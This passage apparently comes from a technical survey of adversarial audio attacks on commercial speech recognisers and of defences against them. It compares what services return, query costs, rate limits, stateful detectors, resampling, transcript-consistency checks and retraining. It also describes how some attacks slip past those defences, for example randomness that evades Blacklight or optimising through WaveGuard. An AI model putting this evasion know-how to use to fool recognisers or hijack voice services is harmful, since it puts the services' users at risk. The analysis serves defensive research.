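Some evidence also comes from speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking. An attack called FakeBob used prediction scores to fool one such service every time. Zheng and colleagues tried 200 of its clips on each of three services that gave no numerical score. Two clips worked on the service run by Jingdong, a Chinese retailer, and none worked on Microsoft's two services. Occam, an attack that needs only the decision, succeeded in all ten attempts on each service. Zheng and colleagues suspect that an upgrade at Microsoft had also stopped FakeBob's clips from transferring, so the missing scores may not fully explain the failure.

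Devil's Whisper can run with or without confidence scores. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, it succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts on the two services that returned scores, Google's and Microsoft's, and in 14 of 30 on the three that did not. When Wu and colleagues retested it, it succeeded in 18 of 20 and 17 of 30. The scores may have helped, but Wu and colleagues suggest that the attack suits some recognisers better, and five services are too few to tell whether the scores made a difference.

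Hiding scores did not hinder Occam, which uses only transcripts. Its average SNR was 15.3 decibels on the three services that hid scores and 13.0 on the two that returned them, although it made only a third as many queries to one of those two, Google's. Hiding scores also cannot stop other attacks that use only transcripts, or attacks that never query the target.

### What services return in 2026

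None of the major services documented below returns its full output distribution, but most return more than text.

OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe can return a log-probability for each token in the transcript, so a customer can calculate the loss of the text that the model produced. OpenAI's *Create transcription* includes a sample response, a sentence of 16 tokens. The model gave the opening "Hey" a probability of 35 per cent, "ideally" 56 per cent and every other token more than 95 per cent. The log-probabilities add up to −1.68, so the whole sentence had a probability of about 19 per cent, leaving aside the end marker. The response does not show which other tokens shared the remaining 65 per cent at the first step. Whisper chooses from more than 50,000 tokens at each step, so for a model of that kind, one log-probability per step is a tiny part of the distribution. An older OpenAI model, whisper-1,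 gives only an average log-probability for each segment of speech.

Google's speech recognition API returns a confidence value for its best transcript and, on request, one for each word. In Google Cloud's *google.cloud.speech v2.types.SpeechRecognitionAlternative*, Google warns that the transcript's value may be inaccurate or missing. In *Chirp 2*, which documents one of its newer recognisers, it writes of the word-level values, "The API returns a value, but it isn't truly a confidence score."

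Microsoft can return several candidate transcripts, each with a confidence value. In *Azure Speech SDK*, Kun (2021) asked on Microsoft's help forum how to change the number of candidates. A Microsoft employee replied that the service returned five and that customers could not change this. Another customer's question, *azure speech to text how to receive nbext with res*, quotes two candidates from one response, "What's the weather" with a confidence of 0.975 and "What the weather" with 0.935. These values cannot be probabilities of the whole text, because a recording can have only one transcript and they add up to more than 1. In its *Speech to text FAQ*, Microsoft tells customers to use the first candidate even when another has a higher confidence.

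Averaging scores also hides information. According to AssemblyAI's *How are word/transcript level confidence scores calculated?*, the transcription company scores each word from the probabilities of its acoustic and language models, then averages the word scores to score the transcript. Ten words scored at 0.9 each average 0.9, but if they were independent, the chance that all ten were right would be about 35 per cent.

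| Service | Returned with the text | Score for a phrase the service did not choose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-4o-transcribe | Log-probability of each token | None |
| OpenAI, whisper-1 | Average log-probability of each segment | None |
| Google Cloud | Confidence for the transcript and each word | None |
| Microsoft | Several candidates with confidence values | Only if the phrase is a candidate |
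| AssemblyAI | Confidence for each word, and the average | None |

Customers want confidence scores to help them decide which parts of a transcript to trust. Soniox, another transcription company, recommends in *Confidence scores* using them to judge overall quality, highlight doubtful words and trigger further processing. The scores may be most needed when somebody has tampered with the audio. In an example from *TransferBreaker*, an attack made Whisper replace a Portuguese sentence about a late train with a subtitle credit and a thank-you to viewers. The output was fluent, so nothing in the text showed that it was wrong. A low score might have revealed the error, but the paper does not test this.

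### The scores an attacker could still use

Token log-probabilities are of little use to an attacker who starts from a song, but they are more useful to one who starts from a recording of the command. The recogniser's transcript of that recording is already the target, so the log-probabilities measure its confidence in the target.

In Ilyas and colleagues' attack on an image classifier, the median number of queries rose 54-fold when the attacker could no longer see the top label's probability. The increase could be smaller for speech, and Occam does not show how large it would be, because that attack does not use scores even when the service returns them. Still, token log-probabilities are probably the most useful output for a provider to withhold.

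Providers could compromise by returning coarser confidence scores. Three levels, such as the low, normal and high that Microsoft's speaker recognition service used, are enough for a customer who wants to highlight doubtful words. Small changes to the audio would usually leave the level the same, so attackers would get little feedback from them, as when they see only the transcript.

### The price of queries

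The 2020 survey listed the cost of queries among the obstacles, but speech recognition is now cheap. OpenAI charges $0.0045 a minute for file transcription and $0.017 a minute for live audio, according to its *GPT Transcribe* and *GPT Live Transcribe* respectively. The table applies both prices to five-second clips, and its last column shows how long the queries would take at one a second.

| Queries | Example | Audio | File price | Live price | Time |
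|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | Genetic search, full run | 25,000 min | $112.50 | $425 | 3.5 days |
| 30,000 | Occam | 2,500 min | $11.25 | $42.50 | 8.3 hours |
| 1,500 | TAINT | 125 min | $0.56 | $2.13 | 25 min |
| 35 | ALIF | 2.9 min | $0.01 | $0.05 | 35 s |
| 0 | ZQ-Attack | 0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |

The table includes the genetic search only for scale, since it could not run on a service like this. Earlier prices were higher. *ALIF* gives a cost of about $1,200 for 300,000 queries to Google's service, or 0.4 cents each, which is nearly eleven times the price of a five-second clip at OpenAI's file rate. Some of the difference may come from billing rules, if a service charges for short clips as if they were longer.

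Raising prices is a weak defence. To make one adversarial clip with Occam cost $1,000, OpenAI would have to charge every customer 40 cents a minute, about 89 times its current price for transcribing files. Even that would add only about $1.17 to the cost of a clip made with ALIF.

### Rate limits and repeated queries

Wu and colleagues mention limiting queries per second as another way to hinder black-box attacks. This would slow Occam more than most attacks, because Occam chooses each clip partly from the result of the previous one and so gains little from sending many at once. But even at one query a second, Occam would finish overnight. A company that transcribes thousands of phone calls needs a much higher limit, and an attacker could sign up as such a company.

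A provider can look for suspicious patterns in queries instead of counting them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes three such defences. The first links queries to an account, converts each into a compact representation and checks whether they are unusually similar. The second, Blacklight, reduces queries to fingerprints and raises an alarm when too many match. The third, boundary detection, looks for accounts that submit many inputs for which the model's two most likely answers have nearly equal probabilities, because a search for adversarial examples spends much of its time near the boundary between two answers.

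A service that withholds its output probabilities still computes them, so it can use boundary detection to check them for signs of an attack. Occam looks like a good candidate for detection because it submits thousands of versions of one clip, many of them near the point where the transcript changes. However, noisy recordings from honest customers would also fall near such points.

The published tests of Blacklight are on images. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight detected 95 per cent of the runs of one rival attack and all the runs of the others, counting any detected run as a failed attack. The paper's own attack escaped detection once added randomness stopped its queries from producing matching fingerprints.

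Similarity checks also flag harmless repetition, such as stills from a security camera. The equivalent in speech might be a phone menu, a voicemail greeting or an advertisement that a broadcaster transcribes every hour. A detector that needs a long run of similar queries gets little evidence from an attack that makes only 35, and none from one carried out entirely on local models.

### Smoothing, resampling and filtering

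A provider can also process the audio before transcribing it, to try to remove the disturbance but keep the speech. Smoothing and resampling stopped most or all of Occam's clips, but fewer of NI-Occam's. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, NI-Occam's success rate fell from 60 to 40 per cent when they averaged each sample with its two neighbours, and stayed at 40 when they used three neighbours on each side. It fell to 30 per cent when they reduced the sampling rate to 12,000 samples a second and then restored it. They think NI-Occam's clips survive because they contain rebuilt parts of a real spoken command.

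*ALIF* reports a similar test on 44 clips that had worked on the services of Amazon, Microsoft, iFlytek and Tencent:

| Processing | Clips that still worked |
|---|---|
| Resample to 12,000 a second | 17 |
| Remove everything above 6 kHz | 16 |
| Resample to 8,000 a second | 9 |
| Remove everything above 4 kHz | 12 |
| Remove everything below 500 Hz | 6 |

A recording at 12,000 samples a second contains nothing above 6 kHz, so the first two rows involve nearly the same change, and so do the next two. The agreement within each pair suggests that the losses come mainly from the missing frequencies.

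All these tests probably overstate the protection, because the researchers applied the processing only after making the clips. If a service smoothed every recording, an Occam search on that service would accept only clips that survived smoothing. Zheng and colleagues likewise expect resampling to fail against an attacker who knows the rates. TAINT already runs its search on audio distorted by an internet call.

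A provider could change its processing from time to time so that finished clips stop working. Ordinary updates have some of this effect, but not much against ALIF. Of the 50 to 100 working ALIF clips made for each service in October 2022, all still worked three months later on Amazon's service, 94 per cent on Tencent's, 92 per cent on Microsoft's and 74 per cent on iFlytek's.

### Comparing transcripts

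Other defences transcribe a recording more than once and look for disagreement. The temporal consistency check transcribes the first part of a clip on its own, then compares the result with the same part of the full transcript. Ordinary speech gives nearly the same words both times, but an adversarial clip may not if its perturbation works only as a whole.

Zheng and colleagues tested this detector on 40 attack clips and 40 natural commands, cutting each at a random point between 20 and 80 per cent of its length. They measured how often it ranks a random attack clip as more suspicious than a random natural one, which would be 50 per cent for pure guesswork. It did so 100 per cent of the time for Occam and 68 per cent for NI-Occam. They say NI-Occam is harder to detect because its disturbance usually occupies only a short stretch of the audio, so a cut often leaves it whole.

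Wu and colleagues tested this check and three other defences on three attacks that hide commands in songs. The other defences were MP3 compression, which discards fine detail, MVP-EARS, which compares several recognisers, and WaveGuard, which compares the transcripts of a clip before and after a transformation. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still succeeded, averaged over five commercial services.

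| Attack | No defence | MP3 compression | Temporal consistency | MVP-EARS | WaveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Whisper | 70 | 46 | 42 | 30 | 16 |
| NI-Occam | 24 | 18 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| KENKU | 100 | 96 | 88 | 100 | 64 |

WaveGuard was the most effective defence against all three attacks, and every defence weakened KENKU the least. Wu and colleagues argue that these defences assume attack clips are fragile or fail to transfer, whereas KENKU's are robust and do transfer because they imitate the acoustic features of a spoken command. They add that an attacker could include WaveGuard's transformation in KENKU's optimisation. Imitating speech may make the commands easier for people to notice, though, since Fang and colleagues' listeners recognised about two-thirds of KENKU's. Defences of this kind may therefore push attackers towards commands that people can hear.

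The percentages cover only attack clips, so they don't show how often the detectors would flag ordinary speech. A service that openly rejected suspicious clips would also give the attacker more feedback to guide the search.

### Denoising and retraining

The most recent evaluation, in *TransferBreaker*, covers untargeted attacks that transfer from a public model to a private version of it. The researchers put two kinds of cleaning in front of a medium-sized Whisper model that they had fine-tuned. One was CleanUNet, an ordinary speech denoiser. The other, diffusion purification, uses a generative model to reconstruct clean audio. They compared both with their own defence, which continues training the model on attack clips. These are word error rates, in per cent:

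| Defence | Polish, clean | Polish, attacked | Portuguese, clean | Portuguese, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanUNet | 10.9 | 64.2 | 14.2 | 62.5 |
| Diffusion purification | 23.1 | 51.8 | 29.4 | 54.4 |
| Training on attack clips | 12.0 | 24.2 | 15.1 | 21.7 |

The denoiser left clean speech alone but gave little protection, and purification roughly doubled the errors on clean speech without stopping the attack.

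Denoising could help an attacker who hides a command in a song. Google offers two options with Chirp 2 for handling ordinary noise. The first is a denoiser that reduces background music but cannot remove human voices, so it might remove the song and leave the command. The second skips audio in which the speech is too quiet relative to the background, which could catch a well-hidden command but could also reject customers who speak softly.

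Retraining can also reduce accuracy. Zheng and colleagues trained a small Kaldi model on adversarial clips, which lowered NI-Occam's success rate to 30 per cent but raised the word error rate on normal speech from 10.7 to 19.8 per cent. The training set contained only five hours of speech, and the work took about ten days on six graphics cards.
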